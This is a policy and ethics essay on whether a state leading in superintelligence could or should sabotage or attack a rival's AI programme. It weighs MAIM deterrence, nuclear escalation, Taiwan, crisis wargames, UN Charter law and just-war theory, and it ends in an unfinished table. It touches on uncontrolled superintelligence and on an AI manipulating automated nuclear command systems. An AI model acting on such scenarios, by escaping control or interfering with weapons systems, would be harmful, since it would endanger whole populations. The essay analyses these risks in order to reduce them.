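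All three premises are open to doubt. Many influential people in China seem sceptical that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence, so China may not see the danger in time. Even if it does, it may fear American retaliation, or expect to catch up by stealing model files. The United States might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. But Delaney thinks most Americans would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. He also expects that a China frightened enough to attack would accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for an American president to stop.

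Delaney suggests that the United States could reassure China by building its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a system without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept this constraint. China would also need a way to verify that the rule was in place.

The same logic applies if China leads and the United States is behind. Russia may have a stronger motive than either, because it has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a state might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing its models. Another state could attack the leader even after the leader reached an understanding with its closest rival.

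### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will make an actual attack unnecessary. One objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. The leading state could add a little more computing power each month without ever taking a step that seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems develop their successors without human help. They add that vague threats can also work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid.

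A company could hand the last of its research over to AI without anyone outside knowing, whereas everyone would notice if the power grid failed. Even a rival that knew exactly where the line was might therefore not know whether the leader had crossed it.

Other critics worry about this lack of information. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold points out that a sudden jump in AI could catch governments by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both points but say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. Their proposals include inspections and regular talks about what each side would not tolerate, which should make mistakes less likely.

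This is a good answer for a version of MAIM that has inspections. But its proponents also say a minimal version needs no new treaty. Governments could have that version soon, and it would give them better tools for attacking each other's data centres but little new information about when to use them.

David Abecassis of MIRI argues that autonomous AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years. They suggest that if Abecassis is right, states could agree on an earlier threshold for intervening. But more harmless projects would cross an earlier threshold, so a nervous government would have more occasions to attack by mistake.

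Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. By refusing all talks and inspections, it would also show others how dangerous it was. They think other governments could then justifiably consider stronger measures, but those measures would make war more likely.

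Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as a way to preserve a balance of power. That defence doesn't cover a leader that sabotages a rival to keep a monopoly. By their reasoning, the rival would be entitled to sabotage the leader. Mazarr would avoid threats of sabotage altogether and rely on mutual restraint.

### Does the case for racing imply a risk of war?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect a war. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that other governments know this. If they are right, the Chinese government will know that an American superintelligence could neutralise its nuclear deterrent. It might attack American data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would also want to keep the war limited. This would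 be extremely risky, but China might prefer it to losing its independence permanently.

They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- **Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence can do.** But then, they argue, it has no need to race them.
- **It might keep its progress secret.** This is unlikely, because a project of that size uses huge amounts of electricity and equipment.
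- **China might think it could win the race itself.** The race would then have to be very close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

If China can steal American research by spying, the United States can't keep its lead, so it has more reason to use force.

The leader's position is worse once it has superintelligence. By then, its rivals will probably understand what the technology can do. They can no longer hope to reach it first, but they can still hope to reach it later unless the leader tries to stop them. If the leader combines excellent security with preventive action, its rivals have few choices besides surrender and war.

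Katzke and Futerman too quickly dismiss the possibility that a rival doesn't yet understand superintelligence. The United States could still have reason to race such a rival if it expects the rival to understand later. Starting early might then carry little risk of war, at least until the United States reached superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion also depends on what each state wants. They think both states would prefer restraint if each could trust the other to show it too. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* instead starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Adding decisive new weapons or the option of striking first makes the model even less stable. RAND's model is closer to the situation of a government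 that thinks it could safely control superintelligence and would benefit from a monopoly, while Katzke and Futerman's is closer to that of a government that fears losing control of its own AI.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Rendall and colleagues generally doubt that a state would attack a nuclear power over AI research. But they point out that states have gone to war when they feared a decisive loss of power, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

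The Cuban missile crisis is a useful comparison because the United States was the stronger side. The Soviet Union had not attacked it and could already hit some American cities from Soviet territory. President Kennedy still imposed a naval blockade and prepared to invade Cuba. The Soviets removed the missiles after he promised not to invade and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

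The Cuban missile crisis suggests that a nuclear-armed state may run a serious risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from improving its position. But Kennedy rejected the immediate air strike that several advisers wanted, and the blockade gave both governments time to bargain. American aircraft could photograph the missile sites, and ships could watch the missiles leave. A leader who demanded that a rival give up superintelligence would be asking for much more, and would find it much harder to check that the rival had complied.

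### When sabotage looks like an attack

Even if the leading state chooses sabotage to avoid war, its rival may mistake it for preparation for an attack. Suppose Chinese engineers find American software hidden in the controls of a Chinese power station that supplies a large data centre, an air defence headquarters and half a million homes. The Americans may only have wanted to interrupt a training run, but the same software could disable the air defences minutes before a bombing raid. The Chinese government would have to guess what the Americans intended, and would probably not believe their explanation.

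Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centres in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger cities. The attacker's purpose would also be clearer if the data centre had its own power supply. But most existing data centres do many jobs at once. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so an attack on it may seem more hostile than the attacker intended.

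A rival might also see sabotage where there was none. Training runs are unpredictable and often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention could help an attacker hide sabotage. If the leader sabotaged 5 out of every 100 training runs, and all 5 failed along with a fifth of the other 95, there would be 24 failures, 19 of them with ordinary causes. A rival that blamed the leader for every failure would be wrong about four times out of five.

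Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, since developers will fear sabotage anyway. Anonymous attacks may deter developers, but they also make war more likely, because a government that can't identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that early attacks will serve as a warning, but they can't if the victim mistakes the sabotage for a software fault.

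Successful sabotage can also leave a rival too confident. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. The leader could not correct the mistake without revealing its access to the rival's systems. AI makes such errors more likely in general because nobody can count it as they count missiles or aircraft, and tests of its abilities are unreliable, so two governments might go to war with each expecting to win.

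### Nuclear forces on alert

A rival that fears a disarming strike will try to make its weapons harder to destroy, and it can do this by sending missile launchers out of their bases and submarines to sea. These are sensible precautions, but a state preparing to attack would take the same steps. The leading state might raise its own alert level in response, and the rival could take that as proof that it was right to fear a strike.

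The risk of war depends less on whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent than on whether the rival thinks it could. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A deliberate all-out launch still seems unlikely, because it would bring about the destruction the weapons are supposed to prevent. Smaller steps are easier to imagine, such as letting local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, or using one weapon as a warning. Katzke and Futerman cite Russian military planners who have suggested limited nuclear strikes.

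A rival might also hand part of the decision to a machine. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Several nuclear powers have recently given assurances that people will stay in control of such decisions. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that all of them would keep their word, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

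Automation would be especially risky against a superintelligent opponent. Today's AI systems are vulnerable to clever manipulation, and the leader's system would presumably be very good at it, so automation could give the leader another way to interfere with the rival's weapons. A less advanced AI might also miss things that people understand. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of military strategy, who thinks an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

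The leader can lower these risks by staying out of the rival's nuclear command systems, even if its AI could break into them. But it would have trouble proving that it had stayed out, and it would give up the information it would most want if the crisis worsened.

If China were the leader, it would face the American generals' warning that a very destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. If China tried to stop an American AI project by cutting off its electricity, it might come close to provoking that response, and it would not know exactly how much damage would do so.

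### Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. China claims the island, and the United States has long supplied it with weapons without promising to defend it. The two countries could fight over Taiwan even if AI did not exist, but the island's chip factories give both another reason to care who controls it.

Export controls could make invading Taiwan more tempting for China. As long as China can buy Taiwanese chips, a war would cut off its own supply. If the leader has already stopped those sales, China has less to lose. It would probably not gain many chips by invading, because the factories depend on foreign equipment and skilled engineers. But stopping production could slow the leader, which would need more chips to make full use of its superintelligence. The leader would keep the chips it already had, so invading early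 would slow it the most.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise warns that American efforts to hold back Chinese AI risk causing a conflict. The risk is hard to measure because China's decision whether to fight would also depend on its military prospects and on politics in Taiwan.

A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI data centres. Delaney notes that attacks on American ones would seem less outlandish if America and China were already fighting. Azure Dragon, an exercise run by the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, suggested that a large conventional war over Taiwan could lead to limited nuclear use. It also suggested that an all-out nuclear exchange would not automatically follow, but that holding back would be difficult. The researchers then ran more simulations with a language model, but they had trained it on data from the exercise, so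 the simulations are not much of an independent check.

If China were ahead, the United States would need Taiwan's chips to catch up. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would then be an attempt both to gain territory and to stop a rival's AI programme, so the United States would have much more reason to fight over the island than it has today.

### What players do in crisis exercises

Because there are no real cases to study, researchers have asked people to act out a crisis. RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI", which it describes as preparation for disruption by advanced AI. Rich Girven reports that the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The sessions lasted two hours each and totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

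*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of Two Moonshots, the most relevant scenario. The players advised an American president, with a simulated National Security Advisor leading the discussion. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed what it considered a test for AGI and asked the government for support.

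The players disagreed about how much it would matter to reach AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The size of the advantage they expected also affected how seriously they considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese AI or speed up American AI. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

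This supports the idea that beliefs about AI could drive a government towards risky action. But the exercise can't show how China would react, because all the players advised the American side. Players may also be bolder in a two-hour session than they would be with real lives at stake.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of another scenario, called Robot Insurgency, in which players advised on the American response to an attack. One of the main things they needed was to find out who or what was responsible. If a rival suffered an unexplained cyberattack, the leading state might need to prove that it was not responsible.

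In Intelligence Rising, a board game designed by AI researchers, several governments and companies compete. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's designers explain that, without a treaty protecting other states' independence, those states may see the leader's AI as a threat to their existence. Katzke and Futerman cite the game as evidence for their view.

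TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The moderator chose that consequence, so it reflects the moderator's beliefs about Taiwan. Losing teams were willing to use force, which is better evidence because the players made that choice themselves.

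Other exercises have found less effect. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the level of a rival's AI made no observable difference to the strategies security professionals chose in crisis games in 2023. Those games dealt with AI as a military tool, though, and people may react very differently to a system that could end their country's independence.

### When could the leader act?

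CNAS (2026) divides the competition over AGI into four phases: both states are trying to build it, one is close, one has it, and both have it. A leading state deciding whether to stop its rival is in the third phase and may not know how long it will last.

If the leader acts early, it will have few of the weapons that its superintelligence might design. It may also have little evidence that the rival is about to succeed. If it waits, its abilities improve, but the rival has time to move its chips, copy its files and protect its nuclear forces.

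Suppose an attack works only if the leading state can get into the rival's systems and the rival's programme is still concentrated in a few places. The figures below are invented.

| Months after the leader's success | Leader can get in | Programme still concentrated | Attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 6 | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The best time to attack is after three months, and even then the attack would probably fail. If the rival had not prepared, waiting nine months would have given the leader an 81% chance of success. A leader that could hide its superintelligence might get closer to that figure, but the size of the project and the risk of spying make secrecy difficult. The leader would also have to give up negotiating, because it can't demand that a rival stop without revealing why it feels strong enough to make the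 demand.

The rival's best chance of destroying the leader's AI is in the first few months, before the leader has built better defences. So by waiting to become stronger, the leader gives its rival a reason to attack soon.

A very fast intelligence explosion might let the leader go from 20% to 80% within weeks, before the rival could move anything. But a rival that expects this can't safely wait to see what the leader does, so it may decide in advance to attack at the first sign of an intelligence explosion, and that sign could be a false alarm.

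## Would preventive action be lawful and just?

Even if the leading state could stop its rival without starting a wider war, it might have no right to do so. International law is fairly clear about open attacks and much less clear about sabotage. The moral question is harder, partly because an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill people everywhere even if no government ordered an attack.

### What the law allows

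The United Nations Charter is the main source of law on the use of force. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. There are two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Article 42 lets the Security Council take military action to maintain or restore international peace.

A rival that is only training a model has attacked no one, so on a plain reading of the UN Charter the leader can't claim self-defence. Threatening to bomb the rival unless it stops would also be unlawful, because Article 2(4) prohibits threats of force as well as its use. Refusing to sell the rival chips is not a use of force, though it may break trade agreements. The Security Council could authorise force against a dangerous AI project before any attack, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain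 and France can each veto its decisions. The Council could therefore act against a project in a smaller country but not against one in the United States or China.

Many lawyers think a state may also strike first if an attack is about to begin. The usual standard comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to a review of the essay collection *Preemption* (2010), this exception has stayed very narrow because of fear that states would stretch it.

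A rival's training run doesn't come close to meeting the *Caroline* standard, because there is plenty of time for deliberation and the finished model is not itself an attack. That might change if the leading state intercepted an order to attack with the model the next day.

The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel defended as protection against a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It recognised Iraq's right to develop peaceful nuclear technology and considered Iraq entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel. A rival could cite the resolution in defence of its data centres, which have many more peaceful uses than a reactor. But the rival might not get a similar resolution, because a leading state with a veto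 could block it.

The United States claimed a wider right in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, six months before it invaded Iraq. The strategy called for adapting the idea of an imminent threat to enemies who could hide their weapons and use them without warning. *Preemptive and Preventive War* quotes President George W. Bush's blunter version: "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long." The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, objects that the strategy claims a right to preventive war under the less controversial name of pre-emption. He writes that lawyers disagree about whether states may strike first against an imminent attack, but that the illegality of preventive war is uncontroversial.

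The 2002 doctrine would suit a state leading in AI quite well, since a rival could hide a superintelligence and use it without warning. But the doctrine was meant for terrorists and "rogue states" that the United States thought it could not deter, whereas the United States has deterred China for decades. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Posner and Sykes (2005) suggest that widening the right of self-defence may sometimes be proper, but they also base their argument on rogue states.

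### Does cyber sabotage count as force?

The UN Charter was written in 1945, before computer networks existed. The Tallinn Manual, a study by international lawyers that does not bind any state, takes the best-known modern approach. It compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of ordinary weapons. Under this approach, disabling a cooling system so that thousands of chips burn out would probably be a use of force. Deleting a month of training results probably would not, though it might still unlawfully violate the rival's sovereignty. Blacking out a city to stop a data centre might well be an armed attack, which would give the rival a right to defend itself by force.

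The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States disagrees and has long claimed that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. If the United States burned out Chinese chips, China would have a right to act in self-defence under the American view.

If the leader sabotaged a rival without using force, it might plead necessity. This plea can excuse a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. But a state can't plead necessity if it helped create the peril. A leader that had started the race for superintelligence, or kept a working safety method to itself, would find it hard to deny having done so.

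### When is a threat serious enough?

An act can be unlawful and still be right. McMahan imagines someone who is about to be completely but temporarily paralysed, and whose enemy has made detailed plans to kill him in hospital. The enemy has persuaded the police that the patient is delusional, and there is no other hospital. McMahan thinks the patient is morally permitted to kill his enemy now if that is the only way to save himself, even though the attack is not imminent. The law normally forbids this because people can go to the police, but states have no police force to call.

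Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, would let states strike somewhat earlier than Webster would. He requires a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger, and a situation in which doing anything other than fighting greatly increases the risk.

A rival that is building AI to get richer and has threatened no one shows no manifest intent to injure. Its preparations are real, but it could use the result for medicine as well as war. Only the third condition might clearly hold. A rival that had promised to subdue the leader and was already connecting its AI to weapons could meet all three. But a leader that fears only an accident can't justify acting under Walzer's test, because a government about to lose control of its AI does not intend to hurt anybody.

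In *Preventive War* (2004), the legal philosopher David Luban expects that if every state had a right to attack whenever fighting now looked better than fighting later, wars would become more frequent and more routine, even among governments that act in good faith. Governments would have more grounds for war, and these would depend on guesses about distant threats, which people make badly. After an attack, nobody could find out whether the guess had been right. Rivals would also have a new reason to fear each other, since each would have permission to attack.

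Luban makes an exception for rogue states, such as Hitler's Germany, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. Only a state that is itself in danger may attack, and it needs evidence that the rogue state is very likely to attack it, perhaps 80% likely. Luban doesn't let a government reach that figure by adding up small risks over many years. A 10% chance of attack each year adds up to more than 80% after 16 years, but a state with so low a chance of attacking in any one year probably has no intention of doing so. A leader who justified a strike by saying that a superintelligent rival was bound to attack eventually would be adding up risks in this way.

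He also rules out preventive war to protect a high standard of living. Otherwise, he argues, Japan could have justified attacking Pearl Harbor because the American fleet could cut off Japan's imports of raw materials. By that reasoning, the leading state would not be justified in attacking a rival merely to keep the wealth and influence that its monopoly on superintelligence brings.

Luban also excludes unintended harms, since a rule that covered them would make any state with large greenhouse gas emissions a legitimate target. This seems to rule out attacking a rival because it might lose control of its AI. He is right that a rule covering every dangerous activity would permit far too many wars. A rule limited to projects that could kill everyone would permit far fewer, but it would also cover the leader's own project.

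### What have the people attacked done?

McMahan thinks that arguments for preventive war usually leave out the people who would be killed. In his view, people lose their protection from attack only if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. He imagines a five-year-old boy whose genes make him more than 99% certain to become a serial killer. McMahan says it might be right to isolate the boy for life, but this would wrong him because he has not yet done anything, and society would owe him compensation. The enemy in the hospital example is different because he has planned a murder.

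McMahan accepts that a government's plans could make the planners liable to attack in the same way. But a preventive war mostly kills soldiers, who may know nothing of the plans and may leave the army before anyone carries them out. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, he writes that he knows of nobody who has argued that people consent to become legitimate targets just by becoming soldiers. Consent is an even weaker reason for attacking AI engineers, who have agreed to less than soldiers have.

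Responsibility would also vary among the people a bomb would kill in a data centre. A director who knowingly runs a system that has failed its safety tests imposes a deadly risk on the world, and may be liable to quite severe force. An engineer who believes the director's assurances is much less responsible, and a night guard is hardly responsible.

A country can also make itself liable through an earlier offence that increases the danger of an unjust attack. McMahan argues that if Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, it would have been breaking the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, and this might have given the countries it endangered a right to act. Training a large model breaks no comparable agreement today. If states signed one and a rival secretly broke it, the leader would have a much better case for acting.

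### Three cases

Walzer has complained that international law has only one name, aggression, for wrongs as different as armed robbery and murder. He thinks aggression is wrong because it forces people to fight and die for the state that protects their common life. Corrupting a few files does not force anyone to do that, so it is morally different from an armed attack, even though the law may treat both as aggression.

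Just-war theorists judge an attack by whether it has a just cause, is necessary, causes harm proportionate to the good it does, and has a reasonable chance of success. In each case below, the rival is a few months from superintelligence and has broken no agreement, but the leader believes the rival is taking serious risks with safety.

**Covert delay without deaths.** If the leader secretly ruined a training run and delayed the rival by three months, it might need less evidence of a just cause than for an attack that killed someone, because people have a much weaker claim to their files than to their lives. To show that the sabotage was necessary, the leader would first have to warn the rival and offer to share its safety methods, unless there was no time. It would also need a use for the three months, such as finishing a safety test that both sides could run.

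Sabotage may do more harm than it appears to, because the rival might mistake it for the start of an attack. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, and the resulting war would kill 100 million people, the expected death toll is 100,000. Sabotage could still be justified if the danger were well documented and the delay would probably reduce that danger. It would be much harder to justify if the leader only wanted to prolong its monopoly. Even if the sabotage were justified, a rival that had done nothing wrong would be in much the same position as the boy in McMahan's example, and the leader would owe it compensation, perhaps in medicines or access to AI.

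**A strike that kills staff.** Suppose the leader bombs the rival's main data centre, killing 200 people and gaining six months. If sabotage would have gained three months without killing anyone, the leader has to justify the deaths by what it can do in the other three. It could save lives by giving a warning, but the rival might then copy its files and move them before the strike.

McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was legitimate. An official Baghdad newspaper had written that the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy", and Israel expected to lose its chance once the reactor was running, because bombing it would then spread radioactive material. He also stresses, incorrectly, that the attack killed no one. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, so even his best example involved the deaths of people who may not have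 been responsible for the threat.

Two hundred deaths could be proportionate if they prevented a disaster that would otherwise probably kill millions. But a strike that only delays a rival may leave it angrier and less careful when it resumes work. The case for a strike would be strongest if the rival were about to run a system that had failed its own tests, and the leader could stop it by destroying a single site. If the rival's programme were spread across the country, the strike would probably fail the test of success.

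**A campaign that risks nuclear war.** The leading state attacks data centres, power stations and command systems until the rival admits inspectors. If this has a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war that kills 500 million people, the expected death toll is 50 million, more than twice that of the First World War. Many of the deaths would be in countries outside the conflict, because a nuclear war would disrupt harvests and trade far from the fighting.

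The campaign would also be unlikely to succeed, since a rival that still has its nuclear weapons can refuse to let inspectors in. To justify the campaign, the leader would have to show that disaster was very likely without it, that the campaign would probably prevent that disaster, and that no less dangerous option would work. A general fear of what the rival might do with superintelligence is not nearly enough.

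### Can a small chance of preventing extinction justify any harm?

Someone who fears human extinction may think these tests too strict. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives on average. Counting future generations would make the figure far larger. On this reasoning, even an attack certain to kill a million people would be proportionate if it lowered the risk that much.

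The arithmetic is correct and gives good reason to treat extinction as more than an ordinary danger. But it justifies an attack only if the attack lowers the total risk, and an attack could also raise it. It might frighten other states into rushing, destroy the trust they need for joint safety work, or make the leader's own AI harder to control by training it to attack. If the attack lowers the risk from the rival by one percentage point but raises these other risks by one, it kills a million people without reducing the total risk.

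No government could estimate the total well enough to know whether an attack would lower it by a tenth of a point or raise it. A government that wants to keep its monopoly also has a motive to overrate the dangers its rival poses and underrate those it poses itself. This motive weakens the expected-value argument that a government should act on its best estimate, however uncertain, because that argument assumes the estimate is unbiased.

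Even unbiased governments could do harm by following this policy. Imagine ten crises in which a government considers an attack. In one of them, attacking would lower the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points. In each of the other nine, it would raise the risk by 1 point. In each crisis, the government has an 80% chance of judging correctly. On average, governments would launch 0.8 helpful attacks, which lower the risk by 1.6 points in total, and 1.8 harmful ones, which raise it by 1.8. The world would be slightly safer if nobody attacked, even before counting the people the attacks would kill. If the governments were right 90% of the time, the attacks would lower the risk overall.

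The result depends on how often attacks would help and how well governments can recognise those cases. Counting extinction as a hundred times worse would not change the result, because it would make mistaken attacks a hundred times worse too.

The argument for attacking is much stronger when the reduction in risk is large and the evidence is good. Suppose the rival is about to run a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and an attack would cut that to 10%. The attack would be worthwhile even if these figures were quite far off. McMahan also thinks the rule against killing innocent people can be overridden if not fighting would be disastrous, although he expects this to be very rare.

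The threat of extinction also defeats one of Luban's safeguards, the rule that only a state in danger may attack. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every state, so Russia, Pakistan and all the others would have the same right to attack as the leader. They could use that right against the leader's own project.

A leading state that thinks a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth killing foreigners should first reduce the risk in ways that kill nobody, such as slowing its own research or switching off its superintelligence until it has better evidence that the system is safe. Even if it needs the system to guard against less careful projects, it could stop using it to make money or design weapons. If it refuses to give up those uses, it does not believe that preventing extinction outweighs everything else.

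### Would the leader accept the same rule for its rival?

Luban recalls that Henry Kissinger, who often supported the use of force, warned before the Iraq war against making prevention a universal principle, because India and Pakistan would then have a right to attack each other. Similarly, the principles that the state leading in AI might use to justify attacking a rival would also justify attacks on itself. If a state may attack to prevent another from gaining the power to dominate it, the rival has a better claim than the leading state, because the leading state is closer to having that power. If a state may attack any AI project that could kill everyone, the leading state's project is the obvious first target.

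McMahan reports a similar objection to the American case for invading Iraq. The Bush administration pointed to Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent wars of aggression and its hostile speeches, and critics replied that all three charges also applied to the United States. An American or Chinese government that cited the other country's military AI, past wars and threats to justify a strike would invite the same reply.

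The reversal test doesn't rule out every preventive attack. McMahan notes Luban's argument that states are not obviously equals in the way that people are, so a principle may treat them differently. The leading state could claim the right to stop a rival whose system had failed a safety test that the leading state's system had passed. That claim would pass the reversal test if the leading state would also let the rival stop the leading state's system after a failure. But somebody else would have to run the tests because, as McMahan points out, most people in most countries think the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just.

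The claim that democracies may attack dictatorships would be less convincing, because a guard at a Chinese data centre did not choose the government and does not become responsible for a threat by living under it. The principle does distinguish the United States from China, and some people would accept it because they trust a democracy more with superintelligence.

A leader that plans an attack may also give its rival a right to strike first. If the planned attack would be unjust, then by McMahan's reasoning the planners make themselves liable to preventive defence, like the enemy in the hospital example. The leader might then say it had to strike before the rival did. Luban takes this problem from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who described a person who might have to shoot another in self-defence to avoid being shot in self-defence.

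### What would the rest of the world's consent change?

A leader and its rival could both accept a principle letting each stop the other from breaking an agreed limit. A state's consent also changes what others may lawfully do to it. If a treaty allowed inspectors to switch off any data centre above a certain size, doing so would not be an attack on a state that had joined the treaty. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane consider how commitments that states make in advance could supplement the Security Council.

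Buchanan and Keohane's earlier proposal, *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), would permit some attacks without the target's consent. A government that wanted to attack would first make a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the Security Council. After the attack, an impartial body would judge whether the evidence had been accurate and the force proportionate. The attacker would face penalties if it had been wrong, as would states that had opposed a justified attack. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that strong states could put assets in escrow beforehand so that they could not refuse to pay.

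Such a review could help with AI, because independent experts might notice that the leader's evidence was weak or that it had relied on its own AI for the forecast. But a public case would warn the rival, and a strike could destroy the records that reviewers would later need. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could also seize back whatever it had deposited. And nobody would be left to penalise states for blocking an attack if extinction followed.

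If the Security Council refused, Buchanan and Keohane would let the government take its case to a coalition of democracies. This part fails the reversal test, because a Chinese leader would be very unlikely to get that coalition's approval for a strike on the United States. It also bypasses a veto that may be useful. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, since it stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. Bypassing it might be reasonable against a small state, but against a nuclear power it could lead to the war that the veto helps to prevent.

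The rest of the world has a strong claim to be heard. People in Nigeria and Indonesia would share the danger from an uncontrolled superintelligence and from a nuclear war, and an attack might also deprive them of medicines that the rival's AI would have discovered. If their governments supported an attack after seeing the evidence, that would be some reason to think it served "the common interest", which the founders of the United Nations named as the only acceptable purpose of armed force. A General Assembly vote would not make the attack lawful, though, because the Assembly can only recommend action.

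A vote also would not make the rival's engineers responsible for a threat. The political scientist Michael Doyle has proposed rules and institutions for dealing with serious threats that are not imminent. McMahan, in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, agrees with most of them but thinks Doyle largely overlooks a moral limit based on who is responsible for the threat. Even with wide support for an attack, the rival would still have its nuclear weapons. Wide support would probably be more useful in negotiations, because a rival can accept limits that most of the world wants, and that the leader also obeys, without appearing to surrender to its enemy.

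## How could the leader live with a rival's success?

The main argument for living with a rival's superintelligence is that a state strong enough to stop its rivals with little loss may also be strong enough to defend itself against them, so it would have little need to stop them. A state too weak to defend itself has more to fear from a rival, but it also runs the greatest risk by attacking, because it can't protect itself when the rival hits back.

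### Does a strong leader need to attack?

The argument is persuasive for computer networks. An AI that can break into a rival's data centres can also search its own country's software for similar weaknesses, with full access to the systems it is protecting. The leader could use its head start to fix those weaknesses in power grids and banks instead of attacking anyone.

The case for living with a rival's success is less persuasive when attack is easier than defence. Somebody who releases an engineered pathogen has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and deliver that vaccine to hundreds of millions of people. *ai and cheap weapons* argues that letting powerful AI spread would quickly put means of mass destruction into many more hands unless governments intervened first. That is a good reason to stop superintelligence from reaching everybody, but a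 weaker reason to stop one rival government, which would face the same epidemic and fear retaliation.

No country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack, so the nuclear powers have long relied on the threat of retaliation instead. The leader likewise doesn't need a defence against every weapon, as long as it can deter the attacks it can't stop. The danger is an attack it can neither stop nor trace, because it wouldn't know whom to retaliate against.

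The argument also leaves out timing. The leader may be strong enough to stop its rival today, but it will need its defences later, when the rival has caught up. A defence will be ready in time if it takes less time to build than the leader's head start plus the time the rival needs, after reaching superintelligence, to turn it into a weapon. If the leader is six months ahead and the rival would need 18 months to build a new kind of drone force, the leader has 24 months to prepare. If the rival could launch a new kind of cyberattack after one month, the leader has only seven, so it should protect its networks first. If the rival later overtakes the leader, even defences that were ready in time may become obsolete.

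The hardest case is a leader that could stop its rival this year with moderate losses but couldn't defend itself in three years. Its present strength gives it no reason to wait, so it would have to rely on deterrence or an agreement.

### What the options require

| Option | What the leader gives up | What the rival must reveal | How the leader finds cheating | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
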